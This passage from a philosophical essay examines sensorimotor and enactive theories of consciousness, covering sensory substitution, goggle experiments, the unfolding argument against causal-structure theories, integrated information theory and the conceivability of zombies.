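As your eye moves onto the card, the short-wavelength input falls by 5 units if the card is red and by 40 if it is white. When the lamp replaces the window, the red card's long-wavelength input rises by 24 units while its short-wavelength input falls by only 4. For the white card, both change by 32. Seeing red depends on the whole pattern of changes rather than on any single entry in the table. O'Regan and Noë credit the philosopher Justin Broackes with the idea that a surface's colour is the way it changes the light. They go further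 and identify the *experience* of red with activity that draws on knowledge of such changes.

They call this knowledge "mastery", and it can be simple enough for a homing missile to have it. If the missile turns left, the image of its target shifts right, and the guidance system corrects for that. A broken guidance system may still register the image but no longer uses it properly. In people, mastery is practical. Hardly anyone could describe how a mug's outline distorts as it turns, but most people notice when new glasses make things distort differently. To see something, you also have to be using this mastery at the time. You know how thousands of things would look if you moved, but you see only what you are currently exploring.

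Even that is not enough for awareness. A driver deep in conversation steers by the car ahead without noticing that it is red. According to the theory, she becomes aware of the colour when she also uses her mastery in thinking, planning or talking, for instance by remarking on it. This extra condition closely resembles Block's access consciousness, which creates a problem discussed later.

O'Regan and Noë think that seeing differs from hearing in the same way that riding a horse differs from riding a motorcycle. The two kinds of riding feel different because of what the rider does and how the horse or the machine responds, and nobody explains the difference by looking for an essence of horse-riding in the rider's brain. Experiences, they write, are "ways of acting" and not inner states, so in their view there is no inner state whose special feel still needs explaining. They accept that experience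 has a qualitative character, but they locate it in the activity.

### Four claims about action and experience

"Experience depends on action" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often gets used to support another.

The weakest claim is that acting causes experiences. For example, you see the door because you turned your head. Nobody disputes this, not even people who think that experience happens entirely inside the brain.

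A stronger claim, about content, is that what we do, or try to do, helps determine what we experience, even when sensory input stays the same. For example, when someone with a paralysed eye muscle tries to look sideways, the scene seems to jump, although the image on the retina has not moved. The philosopher Susan Hurley held a strong version of this claim. According to Schetselaar's *Consciousness as the dissipation of information*, she thought that perception and action depend on the same system of inputs, outputs and feedback, and that this dependence is constitutive, so action is more than a means to perception.

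According to the know-how claim, experience consists of practical knowledge. For Noë, this is knowledge of how our sensations would change if we moved. On the rival "action-space" account, set out in *Knowing What We Can Do*, it is knowledge of what we could accomplish. For example, Noë would say that a tomato on a table looks round to you if you implicitly know how its appearance would change as you walked around it. On the action-space account, it looks round if seeing it puts you in a position to sort it with other round things, tell it apart from flat ones, and fit it into your plans.

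The actions in an action space need not involve the body. Roberts (2007), who defends such an account in *Action and Experience*, includes comparing and categorising, which are forms of inner control. A locked-in patient can do both. Roberts also objects that Noë's theory suits sight and touch much better than taste and smell, where exploratory movement seems to matter less. It is hard to believe that the taste of a lemon consists in knowing what would happen if one moved one's tongue, even though people do sniff and chew.

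The remaining claim is about life. *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, by Thompson, describes living beings as autonomous agents that actively generate and maintain their own identities. Thompson thinks this self-regulation is essential to sentience, and finds it in hunger, fatigue and emotion. He thinks mental life is made up of this and two other kinds of bodily activity, sensorimotor exploration and dealings with other people. His view and Noë's are both called "enactivism", but they differ over what a perceiver must be. Thompson thinks that O'Regan and Noë neglect the self that does the exploring, and the awareness we have of our own bodies while our attention is elsewhere. When you pick up a cup of hot tea, for example, you attend to the cup but also feel the heat in your fingers. A homing missile masters its sensorimotor contingencies, but as far as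 anyone knows it doesn't feel itself doing so, and it is built to destroy itself rather than maintain itself.

### What the experiments support

Blackmore (2001), in *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision*, called the theory the best attempt yet to explain visual consciousness without a "Cartesian theatre", an imaginary place in the brain where an inner spectator watches the show, and suggested ways to test it. O'Regan and Noë, more cautiously, call the theory a general framework that experiments cannot directly verify, and compare it to Faraday's introduction of fields into physics. The experiments they cite are still informative if one asks which claim each supports.

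Sensory substitution is the most striking example. Paul Bach-y-Rita's device turned a camera's image into a pattern of vibrations on the skin, using a grid of at most about 20 by 20 vibrators. In the earliest trials, the camera stood still, and blind users mostly failed to identify the objects in front of it. White and colleagues (1970) found that users succeeded once they could move the camera themselves, and then came to perceive objects as in front of them rather than on their skin. With practice, they could easily switch the vibrators from the back to the forehead. Once, when the zoom suddenly magnified the image, a trained user with the vibrators on his back raised his arms and threw his head backwards to avoid something that seemed to be approaching from the front.

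This is good evidence for the causal claim, and it also suggests that the pattern of movement and feedback affects where things seem to be, as the content claim implies. But the comparison between the two cameras is flawed because a moving camera supplies many views and a fixed one supplies a single view, so users may have needed the extra information more than the control. Giving a passive user the vibrations produced by someone else's camera movements could separate the two. The results support the know-how claim only weakly, because they show that people acquire visual-like skills and visual-like experience together, which would also happen if the skill merely caused the experience. The experience may also be only partly visual. It lacks colour, Bach-y-Rita himself put "see" in quotation marks, and users were disappointed to find that pictures of people they loved stirred no emotion in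 them.

In older experiments, George Stratton in the 1890s and Ivo Kohler in the mid-twentieth century studied people wearing optical devices that turned the world upside down or swapped left and right. The wearers were helpless at first, could get around after some days, and reportedly felt that the world was normal again after about two weeks. Their vision recovered in pieces. A candle that looked upside down appeared upright when somebody lit it, apparently because flames go up. After 18 days in reversing goggles, one of Kohler's subjects saw cars driving on the correct side of the road but still saw their number plates in mirror writing. O'Regan and Noë argue that an inner picture should flip all at once, whereas skills such as reading and reaching can adapt separately.

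The reports of normal vision may be overstated. Linden and colleagues (1999) had four people wear inverting devices for six to ten days. They quickly learned to act correctly, but the world never came to look upright to them. Some of Kohler's subjects wore the devices for longer, so the two results don't flatly conflict. But Linden's result poses some difficulty for both the action-space account and Noë's. *Knowing What We Can Do* opens by asking whether we can really imagine a creature that acts and plans fluently in a world that looks upside down to it, and suggests that we can't. Linden's subjects seem to have come close to being such creatures.

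Kohler also made goggles with a blue left half and a yellow right half in each lens. At first, a white wall looked blue or yellow depending on where the wearer looked, but after several weeks it looked white everywhere. The action-space account uses this result against Noë, although it seems to support him. After adaptation, the light reaching the eye still changes from blue to yellow as the eye moves, so the contingencies between movement and stimulation are new, yet the wearer's experience is the same as before the goggles. The wearer's ability to sort and compare coloured things has returned to normal along with the experience. Hurley and Noë answer that an underlying pattern has survived in "new clothing", to which the wearer adjusts. But it is hard to say what this pattern is without just calling it the colour of the wall.

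A later experiment on colour gives more support to sensorimotor theory. Bompas and O'Regan (2006) had people look back and forth for about 40 minutes between a red patch on the left and a green one on the right. Afterwards, two yellowish patches looked the same colour only if the left one was slightly redder and the right one slightly greener. The effect did not appear when people kept their eyes still during training. Eye movements can therefore affect how a colour looks, which supports the content claim. However, the shift was small, and nobody came to see red as green.

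In experiments on change blindness, people look for a repeated change in a picture, such as a large object appearing and disappearing. The flicker would normally attract their attention, so the researchers mask it by briefly blanking the screen, timing the change to coincide with a blink or an eye movement, or flashing a few distracting blobs across the picture. People then often fail to see the change for a long time, even when they are looking directly at it. In a related study, Haines (1991) had eight experienced pilots land a flight simulator with an instrument display projected onto the windscreen. Two of them landed through a large aircraft parked on the runway, twice, and were incredulous when they saw the video.

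These results count against the idea that we keep a complete inner picture and compare each moment with the last. But they don't show that no detailed representation exists. Simons and colleagues (2002) had someone carrying a basketball ask passers-by for directions, then secretly removed the ball. Many people who hadn't noticed the change could describe the ball when asked about it specifically, so they had stored it but failed to compare it with what they saw later. Even if we had no inner picture, the stronger claims about action could all be false. At most, change blindness shows that attention, a form of inner control, affects what we notice.

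None of this evidence bears on Thompson's claim about life, because everyone in the experiments was alive. Testing it would require a system that explored and planned as we do but did not maintain itself, and a way to tell whether that system felt anything.

### Paralysis, dreams and the difference between causes and parts

The obvious objection to sensorimotor theory is that people can see without moving. O'Regan and Noë call this a special case of seeing and try to show how limited it is. In an experiment by Nazir and O'Regan (1990), people had to tell apart three unfamiliar symbols that looked like Chinese characters, and each symbol vanished as soon as their eyes moved. They needed hundreds of trials to learn the symbols, and then often failed to recognise them just half a degree from where they had learned them. But they presumably saw something on the first trial, or there would have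 been nothing to learn. The experiment shows that eye movements help people recognise shapes, which is far from enough to establish the theory.

A better reply is that shifts of attention also count as exploration, and that a paralysed person still knows what would happen if she moved. This explains the experience of the volunteer under curare, but not obviously that of Strawson's weather watchers, who have never moved and so have never learned what moving would do. A sensorimotor theorist has to say either that the weather watchers see nothing or that attention alone is enough for seeing.

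Someone who dreams of a red card experiences red, even though no real card is changing the light that reaches her eyes. O'Regan and Noë point out that the details of dreams are unstable, so that the writing on a card changes every time the dreamer looks at it. They suggest that the visual system cannot keep a scene steady without the outside world to check. That may well be why dreams are odd, but the dreamer still experiences red. The natural explanation is that her sleeping brain draws on know-how it acquired while she was awake. If so, her body and the world seem to have helped cause the experience without being part of it.

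Dell'Anna and Paternoster (2013) make a general version of this objection in *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Sensorimotor Approach*. Action can help cause an experience without being part of it. Training with Bach-y-Rita's camera, for example, may change the brain, and the changed brain may be enough for the new experience. They add that when a brain area receives signals from one kind of receptor rather than another, this is already a difference inside the head, so sensory substitution does not show that experience extends beyond the head.

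Sensorimotor theorists reply that we experience some things without sensing them. When you hold a bottle, you feel a whole bottle, although your fingers touch only parts of it. The untouched parts send no signals to the brain, so experiencing them seems to consist in being able to reach them. Dell'Anna and Paternoster grant that this is somewhat plausible, but they think the brain is still the most likely source of the feeling. They also repeat a dilemma from the philosopher Andy Clark. If only some of experience is "virtual" in this way, the rest still needs explaining. If all of it is virtual, as Noë says, the claim is hard to understand.

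The reply also seems to rest on a confusion between what an experience is about and what it is made of. The far side of the bottle is part of what you feel, but that doesn't make it part of the experience itself, just as Saturn's rings are not part of a thought about Saturn. The know-how claim can survive these objections if the know-how is in the brain, ready for use, whether or not the body can use it. But the claim then no longer supports the stronger conclusion that experience extends into the world, and it becomes hard to distinguish from functionalism. Roberts accepts this and presents the action-space account as a functionalist theory of experience.

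### The ping-pong robot

Clark and Josefa Toribio raised another objection as soon as the theory appeared. A good ping-pong robot learns how its camera input changes as it moves, and uses that knowledge to pursue simple goals, such as winning, but not by too many points. The robot seems to satisfy O'Regan and Noë's conditions, but few people would say it has even modest visual experience.

Loughlin, in *Sensorimotor Theory, Cognitive Access and the 'Absolute' Explanatory Gap*, explains why the robot is awkward for sensorimotor theory. The theory has an attractive answer to comparative questions, such as why seeing a sponge differs from squeezing it. O'Regan uses "cognitive access" to answer the absolute question of why either activity feels like anything. If two people are washing dishes and one is busy chatting while the other attends to the sponge, only the second feels its softness. In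 O'Regan's 2011 version, a person must be ready to make use of what she is doing and must also have access to the fact that she is ready. In his later work with Jan Degenaar, she must be able to use what she is doing in planning, thought and, for most adults, speech.

Loughlin thinks neither version answers the absolute question. Engineers could give the robot a planner, a model of its own readiness and a voice, and we could still ask whether it felt the ball hit the bat. These additions would give it something very like access consciousness, but the absolute question is about felt experience.

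Loughlin doesn't defend sensorimotor theory itself, but he suggests that its proponents should deny that there is a gap instead of trying to bridge it. On the "identity" reading he recommends to them, experience *is* a kind of doing, so there are not two things for an explanation to connect. If water is H₂O, it makes no sense to ask why H₂O is always accompanied by water. This reply is consistent, but anyone who adopts it must say which doings are experiences and accept that a robot that did those things would feel something. The reply also gives us no reason to believe the identity. Chemists had plenty of evidence that water is H₂O, whereas the evidence from goggles and cameras fits equally well with the view that doing only causes experience.

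### Perception that cannot be acted on

Schetselaar agrees that perception and action form a single process but draws almost the opposite conclusion about experience. He holds that consciousness is "inactionable perception", the part of perception that does not turn into behaviour.

His argument starts from three features that philosophers traditionally ascribe to experience: nobody can fully describe it, compare it with another person's, or analyse it into parts. He traces all three to our inability to divide an experience using concepts. Since he thinks most concepts arise from communication, he infers that experience cannot be communicated. Any action can communicate something, so a state that cannot lead to communication cannot lead to action either.

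Schetselaar then proposes a mechanism in terms of Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If a system's possible states have probabilities pᵢ, its entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Eight equally likely states give an entropy of 3 bits, two give 1 bit, and a single certain state gives 0. He thinks that perceiving something new increases the number of states a brain network can be in, because the network has to cope with patterns it has not met before. Acting requires reducing that number, because a hand has to make one movement. When the reduction is incomplete, some of the information has no effect on behaviour, and he identifies this "dissipated" information with experience. It still affects nerve cells, so he denies only that experience has effects on the scale of bodily movement.

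On this view, a cook who drops the hot pan at once should have less experience of it than one who hesitates. Schetselaar expects a brief dip in experience when people act, not a complete blank, and mentions cyclists who keep their balance without being very conscious of how. He also cites findings that skilled performance gets worse when people try to control it consciously, but these fit equally well with the ordinary idea that attention interferes with habits. His account of the goggles is neater. They change the input but not where things are, so the actions that would succeed stay the same, and he says the experience therefore does too.

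The weak point is the step from communication to action. I may be unable to convey exactly how a burn feels, but it doesn't follow that the feeling cannot make me let go of the pan or say "ow", because something can cause an action without the action conveying everything about it. Schetselaar's view also implies that people's descriptions of their experiences are not caused by those experiences, which makes it puzzling that the descriptions are ever right. He does not claim to explain why dissipated information should feel like anything.

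### Can an enactivist be a computationalist?

Many enactivists see their view as a replacement for the computational theory of mind. Thompson writes that the nervous system creates meaning and "does not process information in the computationalist sense". In *Enactivism and the cognitivist triad*, a doctoral dissertation at Central European University, Gonçalves (2025) argues that some versions of enactivism are compatible with some versions of the computational theory.

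Gonçalves prefers the "autopoietic" version of enactivism, which is close to Thompson's, over the sensorimotor version. An autopoietic system continually produces the parts that make it up, as a cell makes the membrane that holds it together. Gonçalves treats this version as a radical, biologically grounded form of functionalism. For computation, Gonçalves adopts a "mechanistic" account that draws on the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. On this account, computing requires only the right kind of mechanism, not meaningful symbols, and a system's causal structure limits which computations anyone may ascribe to it. This removes one source of conflict, because an enactivist can deny that the brain manipulates meaningful symbols and still allow that it computes.

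The right computation may still not be enough for experience. A silicon copy of the cook might go through the same transitions as her brain while running on mains power and relying on a technician for repairs. If Thompson is right that self-maintenance is essential to sentience, the copy would feel nothing and be a functional zombie. One could answer that self-maintenance is part of the organisation a proper copy must share, but then running the cook's program would not be enough, because the copy would also have to make and repair its own parts.

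## If sense and action are aspects of one self-relation, can it be taken apart?

A living thing that maintains itself has to respond to its own condition, as a tired animal does when it lies down. This makes it tempting to think that feeling one's own state and doing something about it are a single relation that a system has to itself. A zombie would then have to keep one side of something that doesn't come in separable sides. One way to reconstruct the argument is:

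1. A subject that has an experience registers its own state.
2. Registering the state changes it.
3. Sense and action are two aspects of this one relation. Sense is the registering, and action is the change.
4. A thing can lose its parts one at a time, but not its aspects.
5. A zombie would keep the action and lose the sense, so a zombie is impossible.

Phenomenologists such as Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre, philosophers who tried to describe experience closely, support the idea that experience involves registering one's own state. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, follows them in holding that experience includes an implicit awareness of itself. When the cook's hand hurts, she doesn't need to look inward to know that the hurt is hers. Rousse also mentions the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's speculation that there could be awareness that nobody experiences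 as their own. The argument could probably allow for this, since a system can register a state without recording whose it is.

The word "registers" causes more trouble because it has two meanings. It can mean that something in the system varies with the system's state, as a fuel gauge varies with the petrol in the tank, or that the subject feels the state. In the first sense, a zombie registers its states as well as anyone, which leaves open whether it feels them. In the second sense, a believer in zombies will say that the zombie goes through all the same changes without registering anything. The argument seems to work only if the reader takes the word in the first sense at the start and switches to the second in step 3.

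If "action" is used so widely that it covers any change of state, even a stone warming in the sun, then it is nearly trivial that registering something changes the system's state. It is less obvious that this change affects the thing registered. A fuel gauge moves its needle without altering the petrol. Turning your attention to the shirt on your neck does change how it feels, but this shows only that one kind of inner control affects some experiences.

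Suppose that sense and action are aspects of one self-relation. Some aspects can't exist without each other. A road that goes uphill from a village to its church must also go downhill from the church to the village. Other aspects can't be separated within one object but can vary between objects. Nobody can cut the redness off a red ball and leave the roundness, but another ball can be blue. A zombie would be a second being, like the blue ball, rather than a person with the experience cut out. So the argument against zombies needs sense and action to be related like uphill and downhill, and calling them "aspects" doesn't establish that. Anyone who understands the words can see that uphill one way is downhill the other way, but nobody has shown anything similar for hurting and letting go, so that connection would need evidence of its own.

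### Attraction, repulsion and a self

*Why is anything conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024, revised 2026) comes close to supplying the missing connection. It starts from *valence*, the attraction or repulsion that a state has for an organism. A bacterium moves towards glucose without having a category for glucose or anything else. In an animal with many cells, the attractions and repulsions combine into patterns that Bennett and colleagues call tapestries of valence. Hunger and thirst may be equally unpleasant overall but differ because their underlying patterns differ. In their view, an organism constructs even the colour red out of what attracts and repels it. On this theory, therefore, being in a felt state and being moved by it start out as the same thing.

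They back this up with a theorem about learning. Suppose that an organism has a certain number of possible futures in which it survives, and that its *policy*, or rule for behaving, leaves some of them open. The cost of the policy is

```
F = log2(survivable futures) - log2(survivable futures left open)
```

If there are 8 survivable futures and the policy leaves them all open, the loss is log₂ 8 − log₂ 8 = 0 bits. If a fixed, inborn way of classifying things rules out 4 of them, the loss is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit. An ideal learner should therefore fix nothing in advance except the difference between surviving and not surviving, and should build every other category from that. This follows almost directly from the definition of the loss, since ruling out futures can only make the second term smaller. But "valence" in the theorem means only the division of futures into survivable and unsurvivable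 ones, and the mathematics doesn't imply that this division feels like anything.

A self arises when an organism has to distinguish what it does from what happens to it. If a fly turns 10 degrees to the left, the scene sweeps 10 degrees to the right across its eyes. It would see the same sweep if it stayed still and its surroundings turned. Sensory input that an animal causes by moving is called *reafference*. To account for it, a nervous system can predict the sweep from a copy of the motor command and subtract the prediction from what the eyes take in. If the scene moves by 12 degrees and the prediction was 10, the remaining 2 degrees come from movement in the surroundings.

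Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, who introduced the term in 1950, twisted a fly's head upside down and fixed it there. When the fly turned, the scene moved in the opposite direction to the one its nervous system predicted, so every correction increased the error and the fly went in circles.

Bennett and colleagues describe the self formally as a tag. Let *obs* be the set of facts that hold when an organism merely sees something happen, and *int* the set that holds when it makes the same thing happen. Everything in *obs* is also in *int*, and the remainder, *int* − *obs*, can serve as the tag. Suppose, for example, that Bob wants rain and has only ever seen Alice wear a raincoat when it rains. He might conclude that forcing her into a raincoat would make it rain, unless he has a tag that lets him distinguish a coat he forced on her from one she chose. An organism's *first-order self*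 is the least specific tag that still separates what it did from what it only observed. They treat this as equivalent to reafference, and think that felt experience begins with it, perhaps in animals such as houseflies. They think there is nothing it is like to be a nematode worm, which learns but has no such tag.

Bennett and colleagues' view that nematodes feel nothing fits badly with the idea that feeling and being moved are one thing. A nematode is attracted and repelled, learns from this and acts on it. If it feels nothing, valence can drive action without experience. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that all living systems experience the world in some basic way, which would include nematodes. It is hard to see how both claims can be true. Reafference alone doesn't seem to be enough for experience either, since a cleaning robot can subtract the effects of its own turns from its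 camera image with a few lines of code. Bennett and colleagues would presumably reply that the robot has nothing at stake, since they think consciousness belongs to vulnerable organisms that have to keep themselves alive.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that zombies are impossible. They argue that a human who lacked the qualitative side of information processing would need extra steps to do the same things, and would therefore be less efficient than a conscious human and not an exact replica. This may be a good reason to expect evolution to produce feeling creatures, but it doesn't rule out a physical zombie, which goes through exactly the same steps as the person it duplicates and uses the same amount of energy. The zombie also has the same first-order self, meaning a tag that separates its own actions from other events. Bennett and colleagues can rule it out only by adopting a further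 view, taken from Bennett's earlier work, that felt qualities are nothing more than tapestries of valence. That may be true, but it is the same identity that the inseparability argument assumed in step 3.

### States that represent themselves

Self-representational theories of consciousness concern the registering rather than the change. They arose partly in response to higher-order theories, such as David Rosenthal's, on which a mental state is conscious when the subject has a separate thought about it. If the thought is separate, it could occur without the state, and it would then seem to someone that she was in pain when there was no pain. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel avoids this in *Subjective Consciousness* (2009) by having the conscious state represent itself. When you look at the sky, your experience has a bluish quality, and it is also *for you*. Kriegel explains this second feature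 by saying that your state represents itself as well as the sky. Because the state represents itself, it can't occur without the state it represents.

Kriegel also suggests how a brain could do this, using a distinction between a sum and a complex. A sum of stones exists as long as the stones do. An arch is a complex, which stops existing if somebody takes it apart, even though the stones remain. He thinks a conscious state is a complex in which one part directly represents another and thereby indirectly represents the whole, much as a photograph of the front of a house can represent the house.

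The self-relation on this account has parts. Sufficiently precise surgery could break the connection between them, and Kriegel would say that the conscious state had ended, although both parts might go on influencing behaviour. Representing a state also need not change it. The sentence "This sentence has five words" describes itself correctly without changing itself. Kriegel's theory, if correct, would therefore support the claim that every experience registers itself, but it wouldn't show that the registering is a kind of action.

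### Two thermostats

It is easier to see what separability in a mechanism involves with two thermostats than with a brain. Each thermostat is set to 20 degrees and is in a room at 18.

The older one contains a strip with brass on one side and steel on the other. Brass shrinks more than steel in the cold, so the strip bends as the room cools. Below 20 degrees, its tip touches a contact and completes the heater's circuit. The same bending registers the cold and closes the switch, so clamping the strip stops both.

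In the digital thermostat, a sensor writes "18" into a memory, a chip compares this with 20, and a relay turns on the heater. If you cut the line from the sensor, the memory keeps holding 18 and the heater stays on even when the room reaches 25. If you disconnect the relay instead, the reading drops to 17 and then 16 as the room cools, but the heater stays off.

Both devices turn the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise, so they compute the same function from temperature to heating. This means you can't tell from the function whether a thermostat's sensing and acting are separable, and have to open the case to find out.

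Even in the strip, sensing and acting are inseparable only up to a point. If you cut the wire to the heater, the strip still bends in the cold but can't turn on the heater, a bit like a person under curare. But you can't separate the bending from the movement of the tip. Whether a device's sensing can be separated from its acting therefore depends on where in the chain of causes "acting" begins, as it did for the four grades of action.

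The bimetal strip unites registering and doing as tightly as possible, and presumably it feels nothing, so this kind of unity isn't enough for experience. Holding that it is still necessary would be awkward for a computationalist. A programmer could simulate the strip in detail, with one number for its curvature and another for the position of its tip, then use a debugger to freeze either number while the other kept changing. If brains are like the strip and their digital copies are like the simulation, a copy could carry out the same computation without the unity. Anyone who thinks the unity is necessary for experience would then have to deny that the right computation is sufficient.

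Putnam's original 1967 statement of functionalism had four conditions, quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024), and one of them concerns parts. According to Putnam, every organism that can feel pain has a certain kind of functional organisation, and none can be divided into parts that separately have an organisation of that kind. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as one more creature in pain, in addition to the bees themselves. The condition excludes parts that could each feel pain on their own, but it allows parts that only sense or only act. A machine with its sensors in one cabinet and its motors in another could satisfy it.

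Putnam's condition may be too strong even for its own purpose. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block imagines a region of space where tiny creatures fly ships that behave exactly like elementary particles. A visitor who ate the local food for long enough would come to consist of such ships. If the crews can feel pain, the condition implies that the visitor no longer can, although he would behave as before and his brain would work the same way at the level of nerve cells.

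### Deleting a monitor

Someone might try to make a zombie by taking a system that monitors itself and deleting the monitor. Consider a machine that works in steps, according to two rules:

```
next state = f(state, input)
output     = g(state)
```

In a variant of the calm-or-wary machine, the output depends only on the machine's state. The designer adds a self-monitoring bit, *m*, which is 1 if the machine was wary one step earlier and 0 otherwise. In one version, the output depends on *m*, and the machine inspects its hand when it is calm but *m* is 1. In another, nothing else in the machine depends on *m*.

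| Latest input | State | *m* | Output if *g* uses *m* | Output if *g* ignores *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Calm | 0 | Hold | Hold |
| Hot | Wary | 0 | Let go | Let go |
| Cool | Calm | 1 | Inspect hand | Hold |
| Cool | Calm | 0 | Hold | Hold |

If the designer deletes *m* from the version that uses it, the machine no longer inspects its hand. Its behaviour then differs from the original's, so it can't be a zombie twin of any kind. This doesn't show that a real duplicate would have experience, or that the altered machine has lost any experience it had. The machine may have lost only the ability to respond to what it went through a moment ago, much as people can forget what they experienced under anaesthesia.

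If the designer deletes the bit *m* from the version that ignores it, the machine's outputs stay the same for every possible series of inputs. To conclude that *m* made no difference to experience either, we have to assume that whatever makes no difference to behaviour makes no difference to experience. Someone who thinks experience depends on self-monitoring will say that the deletion removed the experience and left an input-output zombie, while someone who thinks it depends on being wary will say that the experience is unchanged. Testing the two machines can't settle the dispute, because they give the same outputs.

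A part can do something even if deleting it changes no output. Suppose the machine has two copies of *m* and inspects its hand if either one is 1. Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, but deleting both stops the inspections. Brains have a lot of this kind of backup, so someone can lose a small piece of tissue without showing symptoms even if the tissue was doing something.

Deleting the monitoring bit also can't produce the more demanding kinds of zombie. A functional zombie would still have that bit, with the same causes and effects as the person's.

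### Networks without feedback

Deleting a monitor removes one small self-relation. It is also mathematically possible to replace an entire network that has feedback with one that has none and behaves the same way over a given period.

A network is *recurrent* if activity can travel round in a loop, so that what a neuron does now affects what it does later. It is *feedforward* if activity only passes onwards. The simplest recurrent network is a single neuron that adds half its previous activity to each new input:

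```
h(t) = h(t-1)/2 + x(t)
```

If a neuron adds half its previous activity to each new input, starts at 0 and receives 4, 2 and 6, its activity is 4, then 4, then 8. Three neurons in a row can produce the same results without any neuron affecting itself. The first receives 4 and has activity 4. The second adds half of that to its own input of 2, which makes 4. The third adds half of the second's activity to its input of 6, which makes 8. This method also works for a larger network if all its neurons are copied afresh for each step. Matching 86 billion neurons, each updated once a millisecond for seventy years, would take about 2 × 10²³ neurons, and the feedforward brain could not run beyond those seventy years.

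*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) calls this replacement "unfolding". The argument relies on theorems that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes, and it is aimed at theories that identify consciousness with a causal structure. One such theory, recurrent processing theory, holds that the first wave of activity through the visual system is unconscious and that experience begins when feedback arrives from higher areas. Another, integrated information theory, measures consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi), which is always zero in a feedforward network.

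Doerig and colleagues argue that scientists who study consciousness depend on reports and on other measurements that they have tied to reports. A recurrent network and its unfolded counterpart give the same reports in every experiment. Looking inside to see which one has feedback doesn't help, because the scientists are trying to find out whether feedback matters. Someone who defends a theory that consciousness requires feedback can either admit that the unfolded network is conscious, which makes the theory false, or insist that it is unconscious, which no experiment could show.

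In their example, a surgeon replaces the parts of someone's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant, which sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient still says that the drizzle is music to her ears. They also describe the reverse case, in which someone inserts a device with a very high Φ into a network and then adds a feedforward stage that undoes whatever the device did to the signal. The network would behave as before, but according to integrated information theory it would be highly conscious, and with a suitable device it could be smelling ham while reporting that it saw a cat.

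Unfolding creates a difficulty for the inseparability argument too. Feedback is the most natural candidate for a self-relation in a network, because it lets the network's state act on itself. The unfolded network has no feedback, but it gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, at least over a finite run. If experience is this self-relation, the unfolded network acts without experience, which makes it an input-output zombie. So someone who identifies experience with feedback can't also claim that action always involves experience, and can at most rule out zombies that keep the feedback.

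Doerig and colleagues stress that they are not giving a zombie argument, because someone can dismiss zombies as impossible, but unfolded networks are a mathematical fact. They also think functionalist theories escape their argument. In global workspace theory, for example, content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many other processes. They sketch a feedforward network that broadcasts content by copying it from layer to layer, so other processes can read it at any stage.

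Critics reply that the argument proves too much. A lookup table could give the same reports without broadcasting anything, so if reports are the only evidence, nobody could test whether broadcasting matters either. To avoid this, a functionalist would have to count a lookup table as broadcasting, which makes the view hard to distinguish from behaviourism. Ganesh (2020), in *C-WARS*, defends the original argument and claims that a broad class of functionalist theories survives the generalised version. Much seems to depend on whether "function" means what a system computes or how it computes it.

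Other critics reject the rule against evidence from inside the brain. Researchers can disrupt feedback in a volunteer's visual cortex with a magnetic pulse and ask whether she still sees the stimulus. This test isn't circular, because she might say yes. The critics also say that we should trust reports only from systems that resemble us in the relevant ways, so it is reasonable to doubt a feedforward robot whose insides are completely different. This seems right as a point about evidence. But an experiment on human brains could support the view that feedback is necessary for experience *in us* and still leave open whether an unfolded brain would feel anything.

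Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that integrated information theory undermines itself. If experience can vary while reports stay the same, experience doesn't influence reports, and nobody can trust what people say about their experiences, including the reports on which the theory's axioms rest. The same worry applies to anyone who believes in zombies, since a zombie's reports are as fluent as a person's.

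*A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* raises a mathematical objection, with proofs meant to show that a static feedforward network cannot capture a recurrent network whose connection strengths change rapidly with experience, as they do in real brains. This is a serious limit on any feedforward network of a fixed size that has to run indefinitely. It is less clear that it blocks the replacement over a finite run, because each connection strength could be treated as a further quantity that every layer updates and passes to the next. The feedforward brain would then be even larger, but the argument doesn't require anyone to build it.

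Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, avoid the problems of size and running time with a tollbooth. Its barrier lifts after eight quarters, so its controller has to cycle through eight states, and three bits are enough to label them. They designed two circuits for this. In one, they assigned the labels at random, and the bits turned out to depend on one another in both directions, which gives Φ above zero in every state. In the other, they chose the labels so that influence runs only one way:

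```
000 -> 100 -> 010 -> 110 -> 001 -> 101 -> 011 -> 111 -> 000
```

The first bit flips every time, the second flips when the first is 1, and the third flips when the first two are both 1. Φ is zero in every state of this circuit. Both circuits use three bits and can run forever, and a driver could not tell which one she was paying.

Hanson and Walker conclude that integrated information theory is false if one judges consciousness by the cycle of eight states, and untestable if one judges it by the labels on the bits. A defender of the theory can accept the mathematics and still think the physical difference matters. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a version of recurrent processing theory on which consciousness depends on the actual causal structure, in which components constrain one another, and not on the algorithm that structure carries out. Hanson and Walker object that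 no test of the tollbooth's behaviour could refute this version.

The one-way circuit has lost only the feedback between its bits. Each bit still flips, so its next state depends on its current one, which is a kind of self-relation. Someone who thinks experience is a self-relation would have to say whether a part's dependence on itself is enough or whether the parts have to act on one another. If self-dependence is enough, every light switch that toggles when pressed has the relevant kind of self-relation.

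## Are zombies conceivable, and what would that show?

A physical zombie is physically identical to the person it duplicates, unlike an unfolded network or a relabelled tollbooth circuit, which differs physically from the system it imitates. Philosophers therefore argue about physical zombies by reasoning alone, and they disagree about whether what a person feels follows from the physical facts about her.

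### Where the idea came from

René Descartes thought that a machine that looked like a human being could be told apart from a real one because it could not use language creatively or respond sensibly to every kind of situation. He believed that human behaviour needs an immaterial mind, so he expected a body without one to soon behave oddly. Zombies became a serious idea only when scientists began to think that the physical world is *causally closed*, meaning that every physical event that has a cause, including the movement of a tongue in speech, has a sufficient physical cause.

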